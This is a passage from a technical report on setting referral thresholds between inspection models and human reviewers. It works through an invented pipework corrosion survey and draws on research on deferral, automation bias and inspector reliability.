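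Muric and Minton ran 100 simulations of 10,000 scores for each of 900 pairs of thresholds and found diminishing returns from extra review. They also found that the upper threshold had little effect on the number of true cases found, which they attribute to scores clustering near 0 and 1. However, their formula would give that result with any scores, because it counts a true case as found whether the software or a reviewer accepts it. Their results also depend heavily on the assumption that reviewers make no mistakes.

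Suppose the reviewer misses a fraction m of severe places but still never sends on a sound one. The expected cost of a review becomes

50 + 1,000(1 − m)p + 500,000mp

and the range in which review is cheapest shrinks from the top.

| Severe places the reviewer misses | Review is cheapest from p = | up to p = |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00010 | 0.95 |
| 2% | 0.00010 | 0.087 |
| 10% | 0.00011 | 0.019 |
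| 60% | 0.00025 | 0.0032 |
| 90% | 0.0010 | 0.0021 |

With the invented reviewer, who misses 10% of severe places, the crew should open any place with more than about a 1 in 50 chance of being severe, without waiting for a desk review. That covers most of what the model flags. Of its 590 flags, 95 are severe, so the average flagged place has a p of 0.16. Reviewing such a place costs about £8,200 on average, because the reviewer would clear some severe ones, while opening it costs £1,000. The average unflagged place has a p of about 0.0005, which is within the range for review. The rule therefore sends people mostly to places the model did not flag, whereas the filter arrangement sends them to the places it flagged.

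The limits also depend on guesses about the plant. If a severe place left closed had a 1% chance of a leak instead of 5%, the upper limit would rise from 0.019 to 0.087. If the reviewer also sent on 10% of sound places, the range would run from 0.0003 to 0.017.

### Setting thresholds from counted misses

All this assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 2 in 100 places scored at 0.02 are severe. An engineer can check this at the upper end of the range. For instance, about 10 of 500 opened places with scores near 0.02 should turn out severe. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (2026) examines this kind of calibration for print defects on electric shavers, using ensembles and networks that represent their parameters as probability distributions.

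Checking the lower limit this way is impractical. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 places in a group are severe, a crew would have to open about 30,000 of them and find them all sound. That is everything the operator surveys in three years, and at £1,000 each it would cost £30 million. Even then, a group with a true rate of 1 in 20,000 would pass only about 22% of the time.

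*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't need the exact probability, only which side of each limit it falls on. That helps at 0.019, because a model can often tell that a place's probability is well above that limit, but not at 0.0001, where nobody can check which side a place is on. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) treats exact probabilities as unobtainable in practice. It instead takes its two thresholds from two points on the ROC curve, which plots the share of defects found against the share of sound items wrongly flagged as the threshold moves.

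An operator can also use known defects to set the lower threshold. The engineer runs the model on 59 severe places that played no part in training and sets the threshold at the lowest score among them. If the places are independent and typical of future ones, there is a 95% chance that the model will score fewer than 5% of severe places below that threshold, by the same arithmetic as for 59 sound places without a false call. The scores don't have to be probabilities, but they must tend to rank severe places above sound ones. One odd curve could lower the threshold enough to send thousands of extra places to review. With 93 known severe places, the engineer can use the second-lowest score with the same assurance. Reducing the miss rate from 5% to 1% using the lowest score takes 299 places, about three years' supply.

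Operators can also start from a limit on risk or on workload. Franc and colleagues prove that the same kind of rule is best whether an engineer puts a price on refusal, maximises automatic decisions within a target error rate, or minimises errors given a minimum share of automatic decisions. The rule ranks inputs by expected loss and refuses those above a cut-off. A manager who sets the cut-off by staffing therefore implicitly puts a price on a leak, even without stating one. If the last 1,000 reviews that the staff can manage contain one severe place, and the reviewer finds 90% of such places, stopping there makes sense only if a missed severe place costs less than about £57,000.

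### Risk against coverage

In selective classification, a system answers some cases and refuses the rest. The standard plot is a risk-coverage curve, where coverage is the share of cases the system decides alone and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. As the refusal threshold tightens, coverage falls, and selective risk should fall with it.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) adds a second measure, generalised risk, which divides the same number of undetected errors by the number of all cases, including the refused ones. The example below compares the two measures. The software clears the lowest-scoring places in the invented survey, and everything else goes to a reviewer or a crew. The split of the five missed places is also invented.

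| Places cleared by software | Severe among them | Selective risk | Generalised risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,410 | 5 | 0.053% | 0.050% |
| 8,000 | 2 | 0.025% | 0.020% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.020% | 0.010% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 0.010% |

One severe place, perhaps a pit that the probe averaged away, has a score among the 2,000 lowest. Selective risk rises again at the bottom of the table because that one miss is divided by fewer cleared places, although the operator is no worse off than in the row above. Researchers often compare methods by the area under the selective-risk curve, which averages over every level of coverage. Traub and colleagues show that this average gives too much weight to such confident errors. They tested 13 ways of scoring confidence on six datasets, and switching to generalised risk changed the ranking of methods on five.

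The counts in the second column matter more than either percentage for setting a threshold. Moving from the first row to the second adds 1,410 reviews, which cost £70,500, and sends three additional severe places to a reviewer. Finding 90% of those is worth about £1.35 million. Moving to the third row costs another £150,000 and sends one additional severe place for review, worth about £450,000 at the same detection rate. Moving to the last row costs £150,000 and finds no additional severe places.

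Still, the step from 8,000 to 5,000 may not be worth its cost. The case for it rests on one severe place, which might have fallen in another group in a different sample. The model also rated the curves for the places in this group as sound. If they look sound to the reviewer too, and the reviewer misses 90% of them, the expected gain falls to about £50,000 and the step loses money.

### Learning to defer

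That last difficulty is the subject of learning to defer, a branch of machine learning in which the referral rule takes account of the person's likely errors as well as the model's. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces it to Madras and colleagues, who in 2018 put human decisions into the cost that the software minimises. In *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025), a typical cost of passing case x, whose true answer is y, to expert j is

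cⱼ(x, y) = αⱼ × [1 if expert j gets x wrong, otherwise 0] + βⱼ

where βⱼ is the expert's fee and αⱼ is the price of a mistake. For the survey, β would be £50, and α would have to depend on the kind of mistake, since a missed severe place costs 499 times as much as an unnecessary opening.

The software learns from past cases in which somebody recorded both the expert's answer and the truth. It might learn, for example, that reviewers rarely miss broad patches of wall loss but often miss small ones under thick insulation. Based on the table of reviewer miss rates above, a place with a suspected broad patch could go to desk review with a p as high as 0.087 if reviewers miss 2% of such patches, while a place with a suspected small patch under thick insulation should be opened once p passes 0.0032 if they miss 60%. The two kinds of place therefore need different thresholds.

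Some versions train the model and the referral rule together, which would be awkward for an operator with a qualified system because it changes the frozen model. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) studies the two-stage form, in which the trained models stay fixed and the software learns only the router, the part that picks who decides. It deals with unbalanced data, which would include a survey with one severe place in a hundred. The engineer would still have to freeze and test the router, since it determines which places nobody looks at.

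*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) budgets the cost of collecting experts' answers for training. In the survey, reviewers' time is cheap but defects are scarce. Having a reviewer read all 100 of a year's severe places costs £5,000 but yields only about ten misses to learn from. Suppose 30 of the 100 are small patches and the reviewer misses seven of them. The true miss rate for small patches could then be anywhere from about 10% to 42%, so the upper limit for review could be anywhere from 0.019 down to 0.0045. With so little data, the evidence can probably support only two or three groups that an inspection engineer has defined in advance, and a learned router would mostly fit noise.

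A newer variant, *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), has the software choose both an expert and a piece of extra information to get for that expert, with a fee for each. The value of the information depends on who receives it. For example, a second reading taken after a hot pipe has cooled might let the model reach the right result but add little for an analyst who already corrects for temperature.

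### Readings from outside the envelope

None of these rules is valid for an out-of-envelope reading, because each starts from the model's score. If the model gives a galvanised-jacketed pipe a probability of 0.00001, the cost rule will clear it, and more readily than it would clear a pipe inside the envelope.

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguity rejection, for inputs whose answer the model can't determine well, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data. Most classifiers learn how a signal relates to its label but not how common the signal is, so their scores can support ambiguity rejection but not novelty rejection. The checks on settings, signal quality and unusual data already handle novelty rejection. Hendrickx and colleagues note that such checks, when kept separate from the model, can't take account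 of where it makes mistakes. The operator therefore also needs the score thresholds for readings that pass the checks.

Out-of-envelope readings need a separate route even when a classifier has statistical guarantees. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses conformal prediction, the method behind the calibrated p-values for unusual readings, to guarantee error rates without assuming a particular data distribution. The guarantee requires new readings to come from the same population as the calibration readings, and out-of-envelope readings don't.

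Without a usable score, the engineer can start from how often severe loss occurs on similar lines. The rate is 1% across the invented site, but it might be 5% on an old line that runs warm and wet, and 0.1% on a recently painted one. The engineer then chooses between a desk review of the existing curve, a repeat measurement, a second inspection method, and opening the insulation. The table gives each option's expected cost per place, including later openings and leaks. The costs are based on a second method that costs £400, misses 5% of severe places and makes no false calls, and on a crew that opens whatever the model flags after a repeat reading.

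| Action | 0.1% severe | 1% severe | 5% severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk review, curve undistorted (misses 10%) | £101 | £559 | £2,595 |
| Desk review, curve distorted (misses 60%) | £350 | £3,054 | £15,070 |
| Repeat reading that the model can then use | £176 | £409 | £1,445 |
| Second method | £426 | £660 | £1,698 |
| Open the insulation | £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Accept a "sound" score unread | £500 | £5,000 | £25,000 |

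On the lines with 5% severe loss, the crew should open the insulation. Elsewhere the best action depends on why the software rejected the reading. Repeating the reading makes sense if the probe slipped, or if the line was too hot but will cool at the next shutdown. It doesn't help with a galvanised jacket, which will distort the second curve just as it did the first. A second method such as radiography is a better choice there, since a thin layer of zinc hardly affects X-rays. An 18 mm wall suits desk review, because the curve is sound and an analyst can apply the thickness formula without training examples.

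More than half of the refusals in the invented survey are ordinary readings. Repeating them would cost twice as much as a desk review and usually give the same curve. Desk review is therefore a reasonable default when the detector is the only check that flagged the reading, provided that the reviewer can refer the place to another method. The reviewer's reliability on unfamiliar curves is a weak point. When 1% of places are severe, a desk review is cheaper than opening the place only if the reviewer misses fewer than about 19% of severe places, and a trial on ordinary curves is weak evidence of the miss rate on unfamiliar ones.

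Repairing a poor recording in software can avoid a return visit, but it may also hide defects. *SafeRestore* (2026) describes a fixed policy that chooses between the raw image, a restored one and human review for each industrial image, and tests the policy against two stated limits on incidents. In an earlier study by the same team, learned methods of sharpening images matched the originals most closely but recovered fewer defect pixels than bicubic interpolation, an ordinary way of enlarging a picture. A restored decay curve could likewise look cleaner but show less corrosion.

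### Referral in inspection experiments

The most direct treatment of referral in factory inspection comes from Karlsruhe. Zander, Pan and colleagues, in *Finding optimal decision boundaries for human intervention in one-class machine-learning models*, consider models trained only on good parts, which is common in factories because defective ones are scarce. Such a model produces an outlier score that rises as a part looks less like the good ones. The system accepts parts below a lower boundary, rejects parts above an upper boundary, and sends the rest to a person. Zander and colleagues choose the two boundaries to minimise the cost per part,

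C = C_f(FOR) × (share passed) + c_r × (share wrongly rejected) + c_l × (share inspected by a person)

where FOR, the false omission rate, is the fraction of passed parts that are defective. C_f turns that fraction into a cost, c_r is the cost of scrapping a good part, and c_l is the cost of one human inspection. C_f need not be a straight line, since a maker's reputation can suffer disproportionately as defects reach customers. Because the outlier score isn't a probability, they fit one bell curve to the scores of good parts and another to the scores of defective ones, then calculate each share from the curves. If a model does give calibrated probabilities, the upper boundary reduces to (c_r − c_l)/c_r. With the survey's £1,000 and £50 that is 0.95, the same limit as for the perfect reviewer.

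They also give a shortcut for factories with fixed staff and few known defects. If people can inspect 5% of parts and 1% are defective, they should inspect every part whose score is more than about 1.75 standard deviations above the average for good parts.

The experiment used PatchCore, a detector that compares small patches of a photograph with stored patches from good examples, on MVTec, a public collection of industrial photographs. Bell curves fitted acceptably for only one category, wood, which had 60 defective and 19 good test photographs. The calculation used those curves, assumed that 1% of production was defective, and varied the costs over a wide grid. It found a solution for more than 90% of the cost combinations, and these solutions cost on average 57% less than a single cut-off chosen to maximise the F1 score (a common measure that balances missed defects against false calls).

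The 57% figure is probably too high an estimate of what human review adds. The F1 cut-off does not account for costs, and Zander and colleagues chose it using photographs of which three-quarters showed defects, although only 1% of parts on the simulated production line were defective. A single cut-off chosen to minimise cost, with no human review, would have been a fairer comparison, and their model can calculate one. Nineteen photographs of good parts are also very few for estimating the tail of a bell curve, and that tail largely determines how many parts a person must inspect. The costs were simulated, and the human never made a mistake.

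The paper's assumption that human reviewers make no mistakes matters most for one of its proposals. When defects are rare, it proposes dropping the upper boundary and sending every high-scoring part to a person, since this adds few inspections. In the invented survey this would be expensive, because each severe place sent to a reviewer who misses 10% carries an expected loss of £50,000, however high its score.

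Two other studies report how a referral route performed on images of surface defects. In *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), the software decides automatically only when its confidence is at least 0.90. It referred 237 of 270 test images (88%) and got the other 33 right, though the exact 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on those 33 runs from 89% to 100%. The developers chose the 0.90 threshold by trial while building a prototype. Their results suggest it was far too strict, because both of the model's mistakes were among the 14 images with confidence below 0.60. Referring only those 14 would have left 256 automatic decisions with no errors, and a confidence interval from 98.6% to 100%. The lower threshold would still need a test on new images.

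*Operationalizing the R4VR-Framework* (2025) combines uncertainty estimates, explanations of what the model responded to, and several different models to inspect steel surfaces. Fewer than 0.1% of images had undetected errors. This is Traub and colleagues' generalised risk, which depends heavily on how common defects are. At that rate, the survey's 10,000 places would have up to 10 undetected errors. If all 10 were missed severe places, they would be one in ten of the survey's severe places.

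Referred cases can also improve a detector. Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026), in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, started PatchCore with ten good photographs per product and let simulated reviewers correct its mistakes by adding patches from wrongly flagged parts to its memory bank. The corrections closed a median of 66% of the gap to a detector built from the full training set. The gains came from showing the detector more normal parts, and corrections for missed defects had almost no effect. Choosing the most uncertain images for correction did no better than choosing at random, so an operator doesn't need a special selection rule for this purpose. Under ENIQ's rules, an inspection operator would have to qualify the corrected version before using it.

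## Designing the human review

A referral rule determines which readings reach a person, but the number of severe places the survey finds also depends on what the crew does when the person and the model disagree. If the crew opens a place only when the model flags it and the reviewer agrees, the survey finds 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 of the severe places, fewer than the reviewer would find by reading everything alone. If instead both read every place without seeing the other's answer, and the crew opens any place that either one flags, the survey misses a severe place only when both miss it. That happens 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 of the time, so the survey finds 99.5%.

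Requiring agreement is called serial reading, and letting either reader raise a defect is called parallel reading. The table compares these with other arrangements. It excludes out-of-envelope readings and assumes that the reviewer wrongly sends on 2% of sound places, which is another invented figure.

| Arrangement | Severe places opened, of 100 | Sound places opened, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone reads everything | 90 | 198 |
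| Model alone | 95 | 495 |
| Serial: reviewer reads only what the model flags | 85.5 | 10 |
| Parallel: both read everything, either can raise | 99.5 | 683 |
| Crew opens all flagged places, reviewer reads the rest | 99.5 | 683 |
| Both read everything, another reviewer settles disagreements | 98.1 | 23 |

Having the reviewer read only the unflagged places gives the same result as full parallel reading, because the crew opens a flagged place whatever the reviewer thinks. Reading the flagged places too is still useful for measuring how often the reviewer and the model agree.

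Improving the model cannot raise the detection rate of serial reading above the reviewer's own 90%, but the reviewer's rate may differ between arrangements. To beat a colleague who reads everything and finds 90%, a serial reviewer has to find more than about 95% of the severe places that the model flags (0.90/0.95). That is plausible, because it is easier to stay attentive over 590 places with 95 severe ones than over 10,000 places with 100.

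### Whether both miss the same places

The 99.5% rate holds only if the reviewer is as good on the places the model misses as on the rest. If the reviewer misses everything the model misses, parallel reading finds only 95%, the same as the model alone. The serial rate then rises to 90%, because the parallel and serial rates always add up to 185%, the model's 95% plus the reviewer's 90%.

A British trial of human inspectors gives reason to doubt the assumption. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, started the Programme for the Assessment of NDT in Industry (PANI) in 1997. Bainbridge and McGrath (2001) describe its first round in *Non-Destructive Testing*. Certified technicians examined steel test pieces by hand with ultrasound. The 16 who inspected most of the pieces each found between 30% and 70% of 20 defects, with an average of 56%.

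The defects clearly differed a great deal in difficulty. All 16 technicians found two of them, while three others were each found by only one technician. If every technician had a 56% chance of finding every defect, all 16 would find a given defect about once in 10,000 times, and exactly one would find it about once in 25,000. Two independent readers at 56% would find 81% of the defects between them, but the published counts imply that an average pair of these technicians would have found about 76% at most. Bainbridge and McGrath recommend multiple independent inspections to reduce random human errors. They are right to limit the claim to random errors, since missing a defect that nearly everyone misses isn't one.

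A model and a person may share fewer misses than two people do, because the model can fail on something a person finds obvious, such as a large patch on an unfamiliar diameter of pipe. But they read the same curve, so both will miss a pit that the probe has averaged away. The engineer can test whether they share misses by giving the reviewer known severe places, including ones the model missed, mixed with sound ones. A year of the invented survey yields only about five model misses. If the reviewer finds four of them, the true rate for places the model misses could be from 28% to 99%. Even at 28%, parallel reading would find 96% of severe places, because the model alone finds 95%.

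### How reliable inspectors are

The PANI technicians had 5 to 25 years in the trade and held the same basic qualification, but their results still varied. The shape of the component mattered a great deal. On a plain vessel weld with three defects, 20 technicians made 59 of a possible 60 detections. On a scrapped boiler with an awkward joint, 11 of 18 reported a defect near the bottom, where cutting later revealed shallow cracking, and two could not interpret the echoes.

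HSE then paid for PANI 2, a trial of the remedies. The British Institute of Non-Destructive Testing's *Programme for the Assessment of NDT in Industry* reports that differences between operators obscured any benefit. However, McGrath, Holstein and Bertovic (2016) report in *How NDT Companies Can Benefit From Human Factors Knowledge* that training and better procedures more than doubled detection in some cases where the defect or geometry was complex. Both findings can be true, because a large gain on a few hard items can disappear in an average across operators whose performance varies widely.

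HSE's *Programme for the assessment of NDT in industry. PANI 3* compared operators' ultrasonic results with their scores on ability tests and personality scales. McGrath and colleagues report that the better operators scored higher on mechanical comprehension and lower on cautiousness and original thinking. A company hiring desk reviewers might have looked for cautious, original thinkers. The findings are correlations, and the resulting recommendation was to make operators aware of their own habits. Bennecer (2018), in *Reliability of Manual Ultrasonic Testing*, gives the PANI 3 detection rate as 52%, plus or minus 17 percentage points.

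Much of this error comes from moving a probe by hand, which a desk reviewer doesn't do. American nuclear plants provide closer evidence, because analysts there read ultrasonic data that a machine has recorded. *Human Factors in Nondestructive Examination* (Sanquist, Morrow and colleagues, 2022) sums up five years of research for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, including interviews with 37 examiners. At the Palisades plant, a crack grew in a tube through the reactor lid, and analysts missed it in eight inspections between 2007 and 2018. The signal was in the recordings, but the analysts took it for a harmless effect of the tube's shape, partly because their training had concentrated on cracks that start on the outside. They also compared each recording only with the previous one.

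If eight independent readers each had an even chance of finding a crack, all eight would miss it about once in 256 times. The Palisades crack was smaller in the early years, so the comparison is rough, but one mistaken interpretation carried over from year to year explains the record much better than bad luck does. At the Shearon Harris plant, analysts missed a flaw in 2012 while working in a cramped, noisy space. McGrath and colleagues add that the two analysts had worked 24 and 17 days without a day off. Neither plant had an independent review of the data.

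Sanquist and Harrison (2021), in *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants*, found no studies of how well people analyse encoded ultrasonic recordings, so they turned to radiology. They cite an analysis of radiologists' errors that reports results published in 1959. Experienced radiologists missed 30% of the chest X-rays that showed disease and wrongly called 2% of the healthy ones diseased. They disagreed with one another on 30% of cases and with their own earlier readings on 20%.

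| Cause of the error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The reader did not see the finding | 42% |
| The reader stopped searching after finding something else | 22% |
| The reader saw the finding but gave it the wrong cause, through faulty reasoning | 9% |
| The reader relied too much on an earlier report | 6% |
| The reader did not consult earlier images or reports | 5% |

These findings transfer imperfectly to pipework. A decay curve is a single line, so a reviewer has less to search than in a chest X-ray, but a colour map of a long pipe run gives them many chances to stop after the first thin patch. Direct evidence is unlikely to be available soon, since *Human Factors in Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)*, a review by the American utilities' research institute, EPRI, found few independently verified studies of human performance in nuclear inspection.

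### Automation bias and rare defects

Automation bias is a tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly. McGrath and colleagues describe a study by Bertovic, of Germany's federal materials institute, in which inspectors used software that detected and sized flaws. Some accepted the software's mistakes, while others distrusted it and changed sizes that were already correct. Both made the results worse, especially for sizing. In the invented survey, if a reviewer always accepted the model's answer, parallel reading would only reproduce the model's results, even though the operator would have paid for 9,410 extra reviews.

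The rarity of defects also matters. Psychologists who study visual search have found that people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. There is little evidence from industrial inspection. McGrath and colleagues include the probability of a defect among the influences on detection but give no measurements. In the survey's queues, about one in six flagged places is severe, compared with about one in 1,900 unflagged places. A reviewer who finds 90% of defects in a trial where half the curves are corroded might find far fewer among the unflagged places. If the reviewer found only 50% of the severe places there, parallel reading would find 97.5% of all severe places instead of 99.5%.

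The operator can reduce both problems by seeding the queue with recorded curves from places known to be severe, without telling the reviewer which curves these are. This makes severe curves less rare. If some of the seeded curves carry a wrong "sound" score, reviewers also experience the model being wrong, which McGrath and colleagues recommend as a remedy for automation bias.

### What the reviewer sees, and in what order

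The reviewer should start with the curve, the calibration reading, and the pipe and insulation details, then record a provisional answer before seeing the model's score or any earlier report. One vendor that Sanquist and Harrison interviewed already does something similar with two human analysts, who read the same data and compare results only when both have finished.

The reviewer should see all earlier surveys after giving a provisional answer. In the radiology figures, readers go wrong by not consulting earlier examinations almost as often as by trusting them too much. Slow changes may show only across several surveys. If a wall loses 2% of its original thickness each year, the change since last year is smaller than the 5% by which repeat curves may differ, while the change over eight years is 16%.

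Hiding the model's answer is harder under the filter arrangement, because reviewers can infer that any place sent to them was flagged. The operator can mix the 590 flagged places with the 800 out-of-envelope ones and a few hundred unflagged ones, so that reviewers can infer much less from receiving a place. Reviewing the unflagged places also provides a check on the model that the filter arrangement otherwise lacks.

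The reason for referral raises the same difficulty. The reviewer needs to know at the start that a jacket is galvanised or that the probe slipped, since those facts affect how to read the curve. A message such as "High probability of severe loss" should appear only after the reviewer has given a provisional answer. After 43 hours with 12 inspectors, Cabour, Ledoux and Bassetto (2021), in *Extending System Performance Past the Boundaries of Technical Maturity*, worked out this kind of division for an automated cell that inspects aircraft parts. The planned system shows an alert for an unknown defect, and the inspector decides whether the defect needs classifying. Inspectors can also check for defects that the system is known to find difficult, such as erosion at a part's edge. This was a design exercise, so it doesn't show whether inspectors working with the cell detect more. Tunukovic, McKnight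 and colleagues (2025), in *Human machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis*, examine the division of work for ultrasonic scans of carbon-fibre aerospace parts.

Once the reviewer has seen the model's score, the rules should make it easier to raise a place's severity rating than to clear it. A reviewer who wants to change a provisional "severe" to "sound" because of the score should have to write down what in the curve justifies the change.

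### Authority, time and disagreements

Cabour and colleagues' design team left the final decision on every part to the inspector, because safety is paramount in aviation. A pipework reviewer with that responsibility also needs the power to order a repeat reading, a second method or an opening without asking the person whose budget pays for it. Otherwise, budget pressure near the end of the financial year will tend to push reviewers to classify doubtful curves as sound.

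McGrath and colleagues cite two experiments that did not confirm that time pressure makes inspectors worse. In one, operators with less time seem to have simplified a complicated task and concentrated on the important information. In the other, performance suffered only when people felt pressed, and heat, noise or the organisation can cause that feeling as much as a shortage of time can. Both the Palisades and Shearon Harris misses happened during reactor lid inspections, which affect how soon a plant can restart.

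Some measures are inexpensive. Cambridge psychologists found in 1943 that radar operators detected more if they took a break after half an hour, and a study of mammogram readers in 2000 reached the same conclusion. The nuclear examiners asked for a separate room, and several restart a data set if someone interrupts them.

The operator should set a rule for disagreements in advance. In the survey, the model and the reviewer would disagree about some 690 places a year. If another reviewer decides those cases, detection falls from 99.5% to 98.1%, and the crew opens 660 fewer sound places. At the invented prices, the extra misses cost about £700,000 a year in expected leaks, and the avoided openings save about £625,000 after paying for the readings. These amounts are close enough that the better choice depends on how often the reviewers miss the same places. In most disagreements over severe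 places, the model flags the place and the reviewer clears it, and a curve that looks sound to one reviewer will often look sound to the next. That favours opening the insulation, or using a second method, when the evidence is unclear. A manager who wants to avoid openings should not settle such cases.

### Keeping the skill

Under the filter arrangement, a reviewer who used to read 10,000 curves a year reads at most 1,390. These still include most of the severe places, so the reviewer gets less practice on ordinary sound pipe and on severe places that the model misses. In *Human Factors in Non Destructive Testing*, Bertovic lists loss of skills among the major challenges as inspectors adopt AI.

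The number of cases a reviewer reads seems to matter. Sanquist and Harrison describe a comparison in which specialists in reading mammograms were faster and more accurate than trainees. Such specialists read about 10,000 cases in three years, against about 650 for a trainee. Sanquist and Harrison also cite evidence that skill in reading one kind of image doesn't transfer to another, so a reviewer can't maintain skill in reading decay curves by reading weld radiographs.

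In ordinary work, reviewers' false calls come to light much sooner than their misses, as do the model's. A conscientious reviewer who learns only from false calls will gradually send on fewer places. Findings from places that crews open for other reasons can correct this, as can practice on cases with known answers. *Effect of feedback and variation in inspection reliability* describes an online tool that shows inspectors simulated ultrasonic images, many of them without flaws, and calculates a POD curve after 150 images. In its learning mode, the tool shows the hits, misses and false calls after each image. An operator could build a similar tool from its own recorded curves.

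### The R4VR framework

R4VR is a published procedure for visual inspection that combines several of these elements. The developer works on reliability, then validation, then verification, and the user takes the same steps in reverse. *Operationalizing the R4VR-Framework* turns this into instructions for factories.

The developer trains at least two different models and adds an uncertainty estimate and a heat map of the areas that most influenced the answer. To estimate uncertainty, the software runs the same image through the network many times with random parts of the network switched off, and measures how much the answers vary. The developer then applies the models to new images, studies those where the models disagree or are uncertain, and retrains. Finally, the developer writes down the conditions for use, which amount to an operating envelope. In the factory, the operator checks that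 the product and settings fall within those conditions, decides the cases that trigger a warning, and inspects a sample of the others, for example once a shift. An earlier version of this procedure had a person make every final decision, which is impractical with thousands of images a day.

The test used public photographs of steel surfaces with four kinds of defect. The two models started at 88% and 85% accuracy. The system gave warnings on 1,665 images, and the developers found 67 more by looking for heat maps that ignored the defect. About a third of the images with warnings had unusual lighting, compared with 2.4% of the others, so the developers added training images with varied exposure. Accuracy rose to 97% and 98%. In the final check, the combined system was right about 96% of the time, and all but six of its errors triggered a warning. In two of those six, the system passed a defective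 part as good.

The lighting discovery shows that referred cases can reveal a weakness that the developer can fix. The result of six errors is less reliable because the developers had studied the same test images to find weak points before retraining. The test also had no human reviewer, and every error that triggered a warning counted as caught. The published figures imply about 6,500 test images and about 260 errors. If a person missed 10% of the errors with warnings, about 25 more would get through, making the total about five times the published one. The paper doesn't report how many images the final system would send to a person, and the developers acknowledge that they had no real production line to try it on.

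In R4VR, a model also helps label its own training data. It suggests a label, an operator confirms or corrects it, and the model trains on the result. In the simulation, this roughly halved the labelling, to about 460 of 975 images. The simulated operator always gave the right label, but a real operator with automation bias would confirm some of the model's mistakes, and the next version would train on them.

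### How review fails, and the signs

Each of the common failures leaves traces in records that the operator can keep cheaply.

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| The reviewer follows the model | Answers move towards the score once it appears, even on planted curves with a wrong score |
| The reviewer ignores the model | Crews open a sample of overruled flags and often find corrosion |
| The reviewer copies the last report | Wording stays the same from year to year, while the oldest recording shows growth |
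| The reviewer stops at the first find | Crews strip the insulation and find another patch that the report doesn't mention |
| The reviewer is tired or hurried | Time per curve falls during the shift, and misses of planted curves cluster late in the day |
| The reviewer reads the wrong place correctly | The measured insulation or wall thickness doesn't match the plant record |

The last of these can survive several checks. Sanquist and colleagues describe a weld at the Ginna plant that staff had misidentified in the inspection list. The examiners followed the listed procedure correctly, but it was the wrong one for that weld, and later reviews by the vendor and the plant missed the error.

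Agreement between the reviewer and the model is a poor measure of review quality, because a reviewer who accepts every model output without thinking agrees with it perfectly. Planted curves measure detection directly. Suppose the operator plants 30 severe curves a quarter and investigates if the reviewer misses seven or more. A reviewer who still finds 90% of severe curves would trigger an investigation by chance in about 3% of quarters, while one who has slipped to 70% would trigger it in about 84%.

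When a crew finds severe wall loss where the survey had cleared the pipe, the operator should recheck the earlier recordings, as the plants did at Palisades and Shearon Harris. If the wall loss doesn't show in the old curve, the sensor was at fault and better review wouldn't have helped. If it does show, the reviewer's notes may show whether they missed it or saw it and dismissed it. Whoever rechecks the curves shouldn't know which one came from the damaged pipe, because wall loss is much easier to see in a curve from a pipe known to have just leaked.

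## Weighing avoided physical work against review and missed defects

An operator uses a model so that crews open less insulation. In return, the operator pays people to review referrals and accepts that some places with severe defects will stay unopened. The invented survey includes enough figures to express these savings and losses in pounds.

### Counting the referrals

The envelope checks refuse 800 of the 10,000 readings, leaving 9,200 for the model. If severe wall loss is equally common inside and outside the envelope, 92 of those readings come from places with severe loss and 9,108 from sound ones. The model finds 95% of the severe places, about 87, and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, about 455. Adding the 800 refusals gives about 1,343 referrals a year. The model misses the other severe places, an average of 4.6 a year.

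Only 16% of the model's alarms are real. The general formula for that share is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the proportion of places that are severe, d the probability of detection and f the false call rate. With π at 1%, the top line is 0.0095 and the false calls add 0.0495 to the bottom line. For half the alarms to be real, the false call rate would have to fall to just under 1%.

The number of severe places has little effect on the reviewers' workload. If the plant had none, the model would still make 460 false calls and the checks would refuse 800 readings, leaving the reviewers with 94% of their work. An operator who wants a shorter queue has to lower the false call rate or the refusal rate, because better painting and drier insulation will hardly shorten it.

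*Automatic Road Subsurface Distress Recognition from Ground Penetrating Radar Images* (2025) reports a similar effect in a survey of 69 km of road in Guangdong, China, where software searched radar images for hidden damage beneath 15 roads. Inspectors checked its 202 detections and rejected 127 (63%), including some manholes. The software found everything that inspectors had found by hand in the same images, but this comparison can't show what both missed. Four of the 15 roads produced 84 of the 127 false detections. False detections tend to cluster like this when something local resembles a defect, so a reviewer may have little to check for a month and then receive several hundred curves from one pipe rack.

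### Why queues grow suddenly

If a desk review takes an hour on average and the hypothetical operator has one reviewer working 1,600 hours a year, reviews take up 84% of the reviewer's time (1,343/1,600), which seems manageable.

The simplest model of a queue assumes that cases arrive at random, that review times vary randomly around their average s, and that one person takes the cases in order. If λ cases arrive per hour and the average wait is W, a case spends W + s in the system, so on average λ(W + s) cases are waiting or under review. A new case has to wait while the reviewer clears them, which takes s each. (In this model a half-finished review takes as long to finish, on average, as a new one.) So

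W = λs(W + s) = ρ(W + s), which gives W = s × ρ/(1 − ρ)

where ρ = λs is the fraction of time the reviewer is busy. The wait is one review time at 50%, nine at 90% and 99 at 99%. The table shows what happens if only the model's false call rate changes.

| False call rate | Referrals a year | Reviewer's time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
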